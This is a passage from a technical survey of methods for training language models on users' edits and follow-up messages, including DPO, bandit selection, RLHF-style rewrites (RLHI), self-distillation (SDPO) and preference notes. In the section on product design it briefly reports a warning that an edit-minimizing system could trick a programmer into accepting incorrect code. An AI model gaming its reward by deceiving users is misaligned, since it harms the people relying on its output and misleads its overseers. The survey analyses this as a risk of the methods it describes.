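When β is 0.1, the weight of a response that users leave alone increases by a factor of about 55 relative to one with an edit cost of 0.4. Editing therefore defines quality in this theory, so an error that nobody fixes doesn't count against a response.

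Misra and colleagues make two main assumptions about users. They call the first the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π⁺(y′ | x) / π⁺(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y′. If the ideal model is four times as likely to write the short email as the chatty one, users must be four times as likely to turn the chatty email into the short one as the reverse. Users can make mistakes, as long as their edits usually improve the text. Under this assumption, the pairs in the log behave like the noisy comparisons that DPO is designed for, even though a user wrote one of the two texts.

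The second assumption is that the user has at least some minimum chance γ of producing the best response, whatever the draft. Together, the assumptions imply that editing brings the model's output closer to the ideal, reducing the distance between them to at most 1 − γ times its original value. Distance here means the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

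This contraction happens because, at least γ of the time, users arrive at the same best response whichever draft they started from. Only the remaining edits can preserve the drafts' errors. At most 40 percent of the distance remains if γ is 0.6, and at most 90 percent if γ is 0.1.

A model trained by imitation can at best reproduce the edited texts, so if users fix only part of each draft, it learns to write partly fixed drafts. A larger log only makes the imitation more precise. The developer could deploy the improved model, collect new edits and train again, a process that the paper analyzes in an appendix. If sampling error is ignored, it takes three rounds to guarantee that less than 10 percent of the original distance remains when γ is 0.6, and 22 rounds when γ is 0.1.

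Preference learning works better with partial edits because an edit only has to improve the draft, and the method's guarantee doesn't depend on γ. However, it needs coverage, which means the logged comparisons must resemble the choices the trained model will face. If every logged draft is chatty, no pair shows which of two formal emails is better, and training may push the model toward text that no user has judged. Learning from cost works best when the cost is a simple function of the response and the reference model already produces good responses fairly often.

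The assumptions are hard to satisfy exactly. Two managers would almost never write the same email word for word, so the chance of producing one particular best text is tiny for anything longer than a sentence or two, and the guarantee for imitation becomes almost meaningless. The balance equation also fails for users who only delete, because they turn long emails into short ones but never the reverse, which makes the left-hand denominator zero. The theory is more useful for its qualitative prediction that partial edits should hurt imitation more than preference learning.

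### Letting edits choose the model

A developer may not know in advance which kind of users a product has. Misra and colleagues therefore train several models and let a bandit algorithm choose which one answers each request. After trying each model once, the algorithm picks the one with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α √( log t / n )

In this formula, t is the number of the current request and n is how often the algorithm has used that model. The second term favors models the algorithm has rarely tried. The researchers set α to 150, roughly the untrained model's average edit cost, apparently in tokens. Suppose that by request 61, one model has averaged 80 tokens of edits over 50 uses and another has averaged 100 over 10 uses. Their values are about 37 and 4, so the algorithm picks the second model, which has the lower value even though its average is worse. The second term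 shrinks as that model is used more, so if it keeps averaging 100, the algorithm will eventually switch to the first model.

### Results with simulated users

The experiment used two tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), summarizing articles and writing emails. Llama 3.1 8B acted as the agent. The source articles came from four domains, each with a hidden list of preferences such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing." A simulated user, Qwen 3 32B, knew the list and edited the agent's text to match it. The paper's own method, CIPHER, infers preferences from edits and writes them down instead of training the model's weights.

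Misra and colleagues created two versions of this user. The strong user applied every preference on the list, while the weak user applied a random selection each time. They collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails from each version, trained models on them, and tested each model on 200 new requests with three random seeds. The test user was always strong, so the weak-user columns below show how models trained on partial edits perform for a user who applies every preference.

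| Average edit cost (lower is better) | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Imitation | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Imitation and DPO in one loss | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Bandit choosing among the three | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

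On summaries, imitation cut the cost by 43 percent when it learned from strong users and by almost nothing when it learned from weak ones, as the theory predicts. DPO beat imitation in both weak-user columns, also as predicted. But on summaries with strong users, DPO did worse than no training (1.079 against 0.946), and the theory doesn't explain why better edits should lead to a worse model.

Models trained with DPO, alone or in the combined loss, tended to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off every method's output once it had repeated 200 consecutive characters. They didn't establish why the models repeated themselves. Likelihood displacement could be the cause, and so could poor coverage, since the log contains no pairs that mark endless repetition as bad.

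The combined loss is DPO plus the imitation objective, which directly raises the edit's probability. It reached 0.209 on summaries with strong users, by far the best result for that task. But on emails with weak users, it was barely better than no training. The researchers chose its settings by checking how well each version predicted 200 held-out edits, and they suspect this wasn't a good guide to how much editing its output would need.

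Misra and colleagues favor the bandit because it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but its gap of 0.159 was only negligibly smaller than the combined loss's 0.161. On emails with strong users, the bandit's average cost was also higher than that of all three models it was choosing among. A mixture of models shouldn't be worse than its worst member, so this must be due to chance, which suggests the results are noisy.

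The researchers also repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B as the user. After training on weak users' edits, DPO still beat imitation on emails (0.305 against 0.387) but no longer did on summaries (0.780 against 0.770). So the evidence that preference learning handles partial edits better than imitation is fairly good for emails and weak for summaries.

### How people edit

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of the summary task, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. The system placed either earlier edits or a list of inferred preferences in the model's context, without training any weights. With the simulated user, both methods reduced editing after a single example and then stopped improving. With people, showing the model earlier edits brought no significant improvement. The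 list seemed to help, but everyone in that group had apparently just cut sentences with little or no rephrasing, and Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had a real benefit. The groups had only 8 to 13 people, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The simulated user and people differ more clearly in how they edit. For summaries meant for children, the simulated user's versions averaged 157 tokens and people's averaged 88. GPT-4o also rewrote summaries that were already suitable unless the researchers first had it decide whether an edit was necessary. People were less consistent and did less work, which makes them more like the weak users than the strong ones. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 participants who hadn't changed the first summary, assuming they weren't taking the task seriously. A company's log would include such people, and their unedited drafts would be scored as perfect.

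People don't edit thoroughly even when told to. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, writers were told to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. Their edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers dropped their planned edit-distance measure and recorded only whether each writer had changed anything.

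Programmers tend to either keep AI-written code nearly unchanged or discard it. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected 53,600 real edits by 1,141 developers who had agreed to share their code. Developers abandoned 31 percent of the accepted suggestions within 15 minutes, and most of the others survived nearly intact. Deleting a suggestion gives it a cost of 1 but leaves no edited text for a model to imitate. A preference pair made from the deletion shows only that the developer preferred no code to the suggested code.

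Whoever designs the log must also decide when an edit counts as finished. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users initially accepted 65.9 percent of suggestions, or 49.1 percent excluding those they went on to change by half or more. A log that stopped at acceptance would record about a quarter of the accepted suggestions as successes even though users soon rewrote much of each one.

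Waiting longer also captures changes unrelated to the quality of the draft. A study of developers at Google, *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025), notes that a new request after an accepted change may be a correction or simply the next task, such as adding documentation. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), only 35.6 percent of later changes to agents' code were corrective, close to the 32.5 percent for human code. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4 percent of agent-written code survived into the versions programmers saved, but the agent had replaced some of the rest itself. Anyone who uses survival as a reward, as some products do, has to separate users' corrections from other changes.

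Liang and colleagues also tested whether models can learn from real edits. They fine-tuned six small models to predict the final code from the AI's suggestion and the developer's first edit, then tested them on other developers' edits. Fine-tuning generally brought the predictions closer to what people had written. On 15 problems written for the study, the best fine-tuned model scored 0.53 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had seen only three examples. In most of their errors, the large models undid what the developer had just changed. The small models made fewer unnecessary changes but sometimes left the code alone when the developer's edit was incomplete. Models can therefore learn something from imitating real edits, but finishing someone's edit is a different task from writing a better first draft.

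### What the log leaves out

How much a draft is edited depends heavily on the editor. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. The median also differed by specialty, at 8.3 percent in family practice and 34.4 percent in otolaryngology. If a developer pooled these edits and rewarded drafts that were changed less, a draft could score well because it went to a physician who rarely edits. Comparing the editing on each draft with the same person's usual amount would remove some of this bias, but it would also hide that some people consistently get worse drafts.

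The worst drafts may never enter an edit log. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting could start from an AI draft or a blank reply, and they chose the blank reply for 42 percent of 919 messages. Of the replies that started from a draft, 43 percent kept more than a tenth of its text, which amounts to about a quarter of all replies. The other replies that started from a draft would count as edits, but clinicians had practically written them from scratch, so comparing them with the drafts reveals little about which parts of a draft were wrong.

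Some of the reasons missing from the log are legal or financial. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians who faced more billing and legal scrutiny reported putting more effort into fixing notes and rewriting them to fit the norms of their specialty. People can record such reasons as they edit. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers assigned each of their 8,035 edits to one of seven categories, and only 10 didn't fit. But those writers had training in the categories and were editing for the study. A user with other work to do, such as a manager trying to get a shipment, is unlikely to label every change.

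Jeong and colleagues also measured what happens when models imitate edits that add facts missing from the models' input. They used hospital summaries that GPT-5.5 had edited to match ones written by clinicians. The trained models included more of what clinicians consider important but also made more claims that the patient's records didn't support. On a five-point accuracy scale, Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94. When nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays, they found the untrained model's version better supported in eight.

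To fix this, a language model listed the changes in each edit before training, checked each change against the patient's records and reversed the unsupported ones. After this filtering, the nurse practitioners judged the trained model's summaries at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine of the ten cases. In the supplier email, the same procedure would keep the corrected date and the formal tone but remove the warehouse hours. Preference learning needs this filter too, because DPO would also raise the probability of an email with made-up hours relative to one without them.

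These filters can't restore a correction that the user didn't make. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other health care, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. All three training methods treat a missed error as acceptable. Imitation trains the model to reproduce it, DPO provides no signal about it because it appears in both texts, and the edit cost doesn't include it.

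A product's design influences which errors people notice. In the programming study *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), highlighting parts of a suggestion changed which parts people edited, without significantly changing how much of the code survived overall. The paper also warns that a system could minimize edits by tricking a programmer into accepting incorrect code. Training a model to minimize edits carries this risk, because users leave errors they miss unedited, just as they do correct answers.

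## Learning from what users say next

A user who writes back instead of editing leaves no corrected text to train on. If the purchasing manager replies, "Too chatty, and the due date is Tuesday," the developer knows what was wrong with the email but still needs a way to train on that message. Two recent methods do this with real conversations. Meta's Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) has a model rewrite the response and trains it to prefer the rewrite. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) measures how the user's message changes the probability of each word in the old response, without generating new text.

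### From paid comments to ordinary replies

Early work on rewriting relied on annotators. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid people to comment on the biggest shortcoming of each of 5,000 machine-written summaries. GPT-3 used each comment to write five revisions, a language model picked the one that best followed the comment, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 31.3 percent of the time. The rate was 28.9 percent for a model trained on the human-written summaries, too small a difference to show which model was better. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries from the feedback-trained model, evaluators preferred it to the human-written one 50.8 percent of the time, or about half.

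In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) used the same recipe for code and kept only revisions that passed a set of tests. This raised the share of simple programming problems that a 6-billion-parameter model solved on the first try from 26 to 36 percent. Training the model on the benchmark's own solutions instead lowered the share to 22 percent.

The comments contributed less than these results suggest. Evaluators preferred the model's revised summary to the original 63.9 percent of the time when Scheurer and colleagues gave the model a comment, and 59.4 percent of the time when they asked it to improve the summary without one. Small models also had trouble using feedback. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got it exactly right 38.5 percent of the time and the next largest 8.2 percent.

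Comments from annotators are expensive, so researchers turned to the reactions that people give anyway. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, had paid crowdworkers describe abstract shapes in a game where a model had to select the right ones. After each round, a copy of the original model used the players' next messages to label each move as a success or a failure. The best version trained only on the successful moves, without rewriting any, and its share of games won rose from 31 to 82 percent over six rounds. To check whether the players had just become better at the game, the researchers brought back the original model in the last round, and it won 33 percent.

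Training on the failures as well made the results worse, probably because a "no" rules out one move without showing which one to make instead. Liu and colleagues had mixed results with a similar approach on real chat logs, making responses that drew praise more likely and responses that drew complaints less likely. With LMSYS data, one small model's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3. RLHI and SDPO are designed to use the content of a complaint as well as the fact that the user complained.

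### Rewriting the response

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* introduced RLHI in September 2025. Its first method, User-Guided Rewrites, would handle the manager's message in five steps:

1. GPT-4o compares the message with the original request and labels it a re-attempt with feedback.
2. A language model reads the manager's past messages and lists up to five points about how this person likes responses, such as "short, formal emails." This list is the user profile.
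3. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in training, revises the draft using the manager's message. Its instructions tell it not to make the text much longer unless the user asks, and to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise.
4. A reward model scores the draft and the revision with the profile in its context. The researchers discard the pair if the revision scores lower, and then apply three further filters.
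5. Llama trains on the remaining pairs with DPO, with the user profile added to the context.

The model therefore learns that the revision is better for a user with this profile. When the manager makes another request, the developer can put the profile in the prompt.

The WildChat users were talking to ChatGPT, but the researchers didn't want to train on its output, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new responses. The users' complaints therefore refer to responses that are no longer in the training data. For example, the user who wrote "i said 2000 + word" was objecting to ChatGPT's essay, and Llama's essay may have been long enough.

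The second method, User-Based Rewards, works on requests that have no follow-up message. Llama writes 64 responses to a request, the reward model scores each one with the user profile in its context, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair. As training proceeds, the updated model writes new candidates. For the manager's next supplier, a short, formal draft could score higher than a chatty one before the manager has seen either. Corrections influence this method only through the profile, so it can't learn from a complaint that the profile leaves out.

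### How much of the gain comes from users

To test personalization, the researchers held out the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model summarized each user's preferences from earlier conversations, then judged whether the trained model's response or ChatGPT's original one suited that user better. The table shows how often each model won.

| Training | Wins on personalization, no profile in the prompt | Wins on personalization, profile in the prompt |
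|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 38.2% | 39.8% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 54.6% | 62.5% |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 52.7% | 54.2% |
| Rewards that use the profile | 61.0% | 62.3% |

The main result is a rise from 38.2 to 62.5 percent, but 14.3 of those 24.3 points also appeared when Llama answered the requests again without seeing its earlier draft or the user's complaint. The complaint added 2.1 points when the prompt contained no profile and 7.9 points when it contained one. The untrained model gained only 1.6 points from the profile, so training on corrections seems to have helped mainly by teaching the model to use a profile.

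The 61.0 percent in the last row is more puzzling, because that model scored well on personalization without a user profile. It probably did so because most users want similar things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5 percent preferred a serious tone, only 4.9 percent preferred a casual one, and 77.1 percent wanted clearly structured responses. A model that has learned to be serious and structured will match most profiles by default. That is an improvement, but the model has learned preferences closer to the average user's than to the manager's.

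Results were similar on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's and the win rate is corrected for length. Training with profile-based rewards raised Llama's win rate from 20.9 to 77.9 percent, but training with rewards that didn't use profiles raised it to 77.0, so nearly all of the gain came from the reward model and the choice of requests. Before the length correction, the profile-based version led by 83.4 to 73.3, which suggests that it wrote longer answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the two versions scored 64.3 and 64.4. Knowledge about users therefore did little to make the model better in general, but these benchmarks have no individual users, so they can't show whether profiles help with personalization.

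People judged the results in only one of the RLHI tests. Ten participants each evaluated 50 conversation turns without knowing which model had written which response. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained one 72.6 percent of the time, and the model trained with profile-based rewards 74.0 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the training improved the responses. But the participants stood in for the WildChat users, and they compared the trained models with the untrained one, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice the part of the gain that came from user feedback.

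Drawing on many users did help. The researchers found that a model trained on conversations from 1,268 people did better than one trained on about the same amount of data from 10 people. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found the same in *WildReward* when they trained reward models on two equally large datasets, one with ten times as many users. But more users bring more kinds of requests as well as more kinds of feedback, and neither experiment separates their effects.

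### What the filter keeps and what it removes

The gains from RLHI's rewrites depend heavily on the filter. Training raised the score on the test with held-out users by 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. On the standard benchmarks, the gains were 17.7 points with the filter and 3.3 without it. The researchers blame the noise in real conversations, which include unclear requests, harmful feedback and complaints that contradict the user's earlier requests.

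This may be one reason Liu and colleagues found so little benefit from rewriting responses with the user's complaint. They didn't filter the rewrites, and they trained their models by imitation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also tested imitation, which did worse than training on preference pairs.

The filter is crude, though. It keeps a pair only if the revision scores zero to one point higher than the draft, and only if the draft has a length of at least 1,878 and meets a minimum reward. The rules come from earlier research on selecting good prompts, which treats short rejected responses and large score gaps as signs of an unclear request. If the length is in characters, the minimum is about 300 words, and many email drafts would be too short. The limit on the gap also removes the pairs in which, according to the reward model, the user's complaint led to the largest improvement.

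The reward model can also override the user's judgment. Its input includes the user's profile but apparently not the complaint, so it may miss improvements that contain something new to it, as the LLM judges did in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments. The filter would then discard some of the most informative corrections along with the noise.

One alternative is to train the reward model on users' reactions. Peng and colleagues had a language model sort WildChat follow-up messages by how satisfied the user seemed, then discarded the neutral ones. This left 186,000 examples with labels from 1 (rejection) through 2 (pointing out an error) and 3 (engagement) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). For a new response, the reward model estimates the probability that the user's reaction, y, would be above each of the first three levels, and adds them up:

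R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. The larger of Peng and colleagues' two models chose the better answer 69.7 percent of the time on a test designed to detect reward models that rate style above accuracy. The best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 62.8 percent. But on RewardBench, a more general test, Peng and colleagues' larger model scored 86.0 percent and the best conventional model scored 95.1 percent.

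The two projects also interpret some messages in opposite ways. RLHI counted the WildChat user's second question about hoods as a complaint about the first answer, which would make that answer the rejected half of a preference pair. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of interest, so their system would give the same answer a fairly high reward.

A reward model trained on users' reactions is also sensitive to a few wrong labels. Some users had complained when the model rightly refused a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that counted these refusals as bad responses, about 0.3 percent of the data. Without the corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent on sensitive requests, where it should prefer a refusal, and rose from 72.0 to 97.0 percent on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer. The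 uncorrected labels had therefore taught it to prefer an answer to a refusal for almost every request.

### Scoring the old response again

SDPO, the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues introduced in March 2026, needs neither a rewrite nor a reward model. The model goes through its old response twice and computes the probability of every token. The first time, it has only the conversation up to that point. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The score for each token is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

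Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here x is the conversation before the response, o is the user's follow-up message, yᵢ is the token being scored, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the response before it. A positive score means that the token looks better in hindsight. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the scores for the first three tokens might look like this:

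| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with the follow-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

The response goes wrong at the comma, since a model that followed the instruction would have stopped after "YES." The complaint lowers the comma's probability from 0.6 to 0.05 (ln(0.05/0.6) = −2.48). It barely affects the next word, because some explanation is bound to follow a comma. Training therefore strongly discourages the comma and leaves the correct answer alone, whereas a thumbs-down on the whole response would count against the "YES" too.

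Each training step changes the weights to raise or lower each token's log-probability in proportion to its score. If the model generated the response itself, these steps on average move its ordinary behavior toward its behavior when given the complaint. Training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Here the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher is given what the user said next.

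The method also largely removes the need to find corrections first. When Kleine Buening and colleagues scored a friendly email to a teammate using the follow-up "What is 27*4?", the scores were close to zero throughout, because the question had nothing to do with the email. When the follow-up asked for a formal, professional tone, words such as "Quick," "Hey" and "Just" got large negative scores. The manager's complaint about the chatty draft would presumably give similar words negative scores too.

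How well this works should depend on how much the follow-up message explains. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model on reasoning problems and varied what they showed the teacher. Showing it a step-by-step critique of the student's attempt led to accuracy 5.27 points higher than showing it the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) offers a reason. The teacher shifted probability toward self-correction after a mistake only when its context described what was wrong, not when it contained just a correct solution.

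The critiques in both studies came from language models, and users are rarely as thorough. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that raw feedback often shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure. Complaints that include the fix, which helped models most in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, should therefore also be the most useful for SDPO.

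### The link to the user's hidden reward

Alignment research often assumes that each user has a hidden reward, r(x, y), which measures how much they value response y in conversation x. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, the average score of a whole response is related to this reward:

average over follow-ups of log [ π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

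The result rests on two main assumptions. First, users choose their next message according to how rewarding the rest of the conversation will be, so a message becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. The term Z makes the probabilities of all possible messages add up to 1. Second, the model uses the follow-up message as evidence according to Bayes' rule, so it would favor the responses that were most likely to lead to that message.

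The authors call these assumptions clearly idealized and use the result only to provide intuition. But even the intuition has a problem. Z depends on the response, so raising the left-hand side isn't the same as raising the reward. Suppose one response is worth one unit more than another whatever the user says next. Then r and log Z are both one higher for the better response, so their difference is the same for both responses and the method would not favor the better one.

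The Bayesian assumption also conflicts with the YES or NO example. People are much more likely to say "I said YES or NO only" after "YES, water is wet" than after a plain "YES." A model that followed Bayes' rule would take the complaint as evidence that the response had been too long, and so make the long response more likely. Real models make it less likely because they treat the complaint as an instruction. SDPO depends on that behavior, so the case for it has to come from experiments.

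### Results with real conversations and simulated users

In the main experiment, the researchers trained on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected because the users gave feedback. They also trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the hard prompts are math and coding tasks from a newer version of Arena-Hard.

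| Model and training data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, selected conversations | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small, and the table gives no error margins, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. Training on random, unfiltered conversations did surprisingly little damage, given how badly RLHI's rewrites did without a filter. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the damage was probably small partly because irrelevant messages have little effect under SDPO.

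Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that SDPO works best with models that can interpret follow-up messages reliably, which would explain why Qwen3-4B got worse on hard prompts. But this small model also had by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval, 8.2 points, so that ability can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps it had more to learn about style, which matters more on AlpacaEval than on math and coding tasks.

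The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the ChatGPT responses in the conversations. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so SDPO's gains didn't come from copying those responses. A stricter test would be to shuffle the follow-up messages between conversations before training, which would show how much the content of the user's message matters.

All the results on personal learning come from simulated users. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B played a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and Qwen3-4B learned from its reactions. The trained model beat its original version more than 85 percent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 percent of the time after 200. It did at least as well as an untrained model with the user's preferences in its prompt. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed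 what it had learned.

In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated a user who introduced three preferences, 500 interactions apart, about emojis, filler praise and heavy formatting. The model being trained learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones, though the three did not conflict.

Real users would probably teach a model more slowly than the simulated user, which had a fixed preference and reacted to every response. In WildChat, a little over a third of follow-up messages are re-attempts with feedback, so collecting 50 of them would take around 140 follow-up messages, and many of those 50 would be about something other than style. In each experiment, the same language model played the user and judged the results, so the trained model may have learned the language model's idea of "casual," which might not match the manager's.

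### What each method needs and where it fails

| | RLHI, rewrites | RLHI, profile-based rewards | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the user | A follow-up message with feedback, plus past conversations | Past conversations | Any follow-up message |
| Needed from the developer | A message classifier, a model to write revisions and a reward model | A reward model and 64 responses per request | Two scorings of each old response |
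| Main weakness | The filter rejects good corrections or keeps bad ones | The profile is wrong, or the reward model misapplies it | The model misunderstands the message or accepts a false complaint |
| Evidence from real people | Real conversations, and 10 people as judges | Real conversations, and 10 people as judges | Real conversations, but no human judges |

The benchmark scores don't show which method is better, because the two papers trained different models and Qwen3 was much stronger than Llama to begin with. The logs also create a different problem for each method. RLHI keeps the users' complaints but replaces the responses they were about. SDPO keeps the original pairs, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote those responses, so the model in training gets scores for mistakes it might never have made. Chen, Gul and colleagues avoided both problems by training their model on reactions to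 its own moves. A company could do the same with its own deployment log.

The methods also differ when a follow-up message contains new information. Suppose the manager writes, "Add that the warehouse closes at noon on Friday." An RLHI rewrite would include the closing time, so training on it carries the same risk of unsupported claims as training on the manager's edit. SDPO, as the researchers ran it, scores only the words in the old draft, which don't include the warehouse hours, so it can't directly reward the model for inventing such details. But if the draft was otherwise fine, the model also learns very little from the message, because SDPO can't train it on a sentence the draft lacks.

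A false complaint is more dangerous for SDPO. If the manager misreads the order confirmation and insists the due date is Thursday, a model that accepts the complaint will lower the probability of the correct date. RLHI's reward model might catch the error if it scores the emails against the order confirmation and not just on polish.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that draws two training signals from the user's next message, one for how good the assistant's response was and one for how it should have been different. The system collects these signals on a separate server while the assistant is in use, so that training doesn't slow down the replies.

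## Where a personal preference is stored

Once a developer knows that the purchasing manager wants short, formal emails to suppliers, the system has to store that preference for the next time a shipment is late. It can store a note that is included with each request to the model, a profile that a reward model uses to score responses, or a set of weights used only for the manager's requests. All three can produce the right email, but they differ in cost, in whether the manager can see and correct what the system has recorded, and in how much remains after the record is deleted.

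Most products store a user's preferences in notes and keep the model's weights the same for everyone. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer personalization, and *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deployed assistants typically provide it by adding information about the user to the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation starts.

### Turning edits into notes

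CIPHER, from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, was an early method for learning from edits without training. When the manager asks for another supplier email, it works as follows:

1. The system converts the request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the most similar requests in the manager's history, for example the top five.
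2. Each past request comes with a short description of what the manager seemed to want. A language model merges the five descriptions into one, such as "brief, formal, gets to the point."
3. The system adds this description to the prompt, and the model writes a draft.
4. The manager edits the draft. If the edit cost is above a set threshold, a language model compares the two versions and writes a description that explains the changes. Otherwise, the system keeps the description it has just used.
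5. The system stores the description with the vector for this request.

Without the threshold in step 4, the model would have to generate an explanation even when the manager makes no edits. If the manager sent a draft unchanged because it was already short and formal, the model would wrongly infer that the manager has no preferences.

Storing each description with its context also matters. In the paper's own runs of the summary and email tasks, GPT-4 played a user whose preferred style depended on the kind of document, which the system didn't know. The table shows how many tokens this simulated user changed over 200 requests.

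| What the model received | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all requests, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past drafts with their edits | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER's merged description | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Using a single description of the user's preferences for every document made the summaries worse than no learning at all, probably because it applied one style to documents that needed another. CIPHER reduced editing on summaries by almost a third, but this closed only about 37 percent of the gap between knowing nothing and knowing the true preferences. Its descriptions for summaries were closer to the right style than to the other four only 48 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. On emails, its best version, which used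 a different measure of similarity, reduced editing by 73 percent.

CIPHER also assumes that every edit comes from a hidden preference. That was true of the simulated user, but the manager's edit also corrected a date and added the warehouse hours. A language model asked to explain those changes might mistake the corrected date for a preference for Tuesdays.

There is little evidence from people. Three people edited a mix of outputs from CIPHER and from a model that knew the true preferences, and changed about twice as much of CIPHER's text (211 tokens against 98). The researchers had told them which preferences to enforce, so this doesn't test whether CIPHER can learn what a person wants. Gröner and Chiou's small study did test that, and found no real benefit from a list of inferred preferences.

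### Asking before acting

CIPHER learns only after the user has fixed a draft. For an agent that buys things or moves objects, it may be better to ask first. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine questions and corrections in a system from Meta called PAHF. It keeps a separate collection of short notes for each user and searches them before every task. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks a question and saves the answer. Then it acts. If the user objects, a language model decides whether the objection says anything worth keeping and condenses it into a note. When the new note is similar enough to an existing one, the model merges the two and replaces the old text. Otherwise, the system adds the new note. (When a new preference should overwrite an old one is a harder question, which a later section takes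 up.)

In the paper's example, an agent asks Kate for her favorite drink and learns that it is Coke. The next day the agent brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea at such times. Later her taste shifts to coffee. The agent had no reason to ask before either mistake because its notes seemed to cover her preference, so only a correction could reveal the problem.

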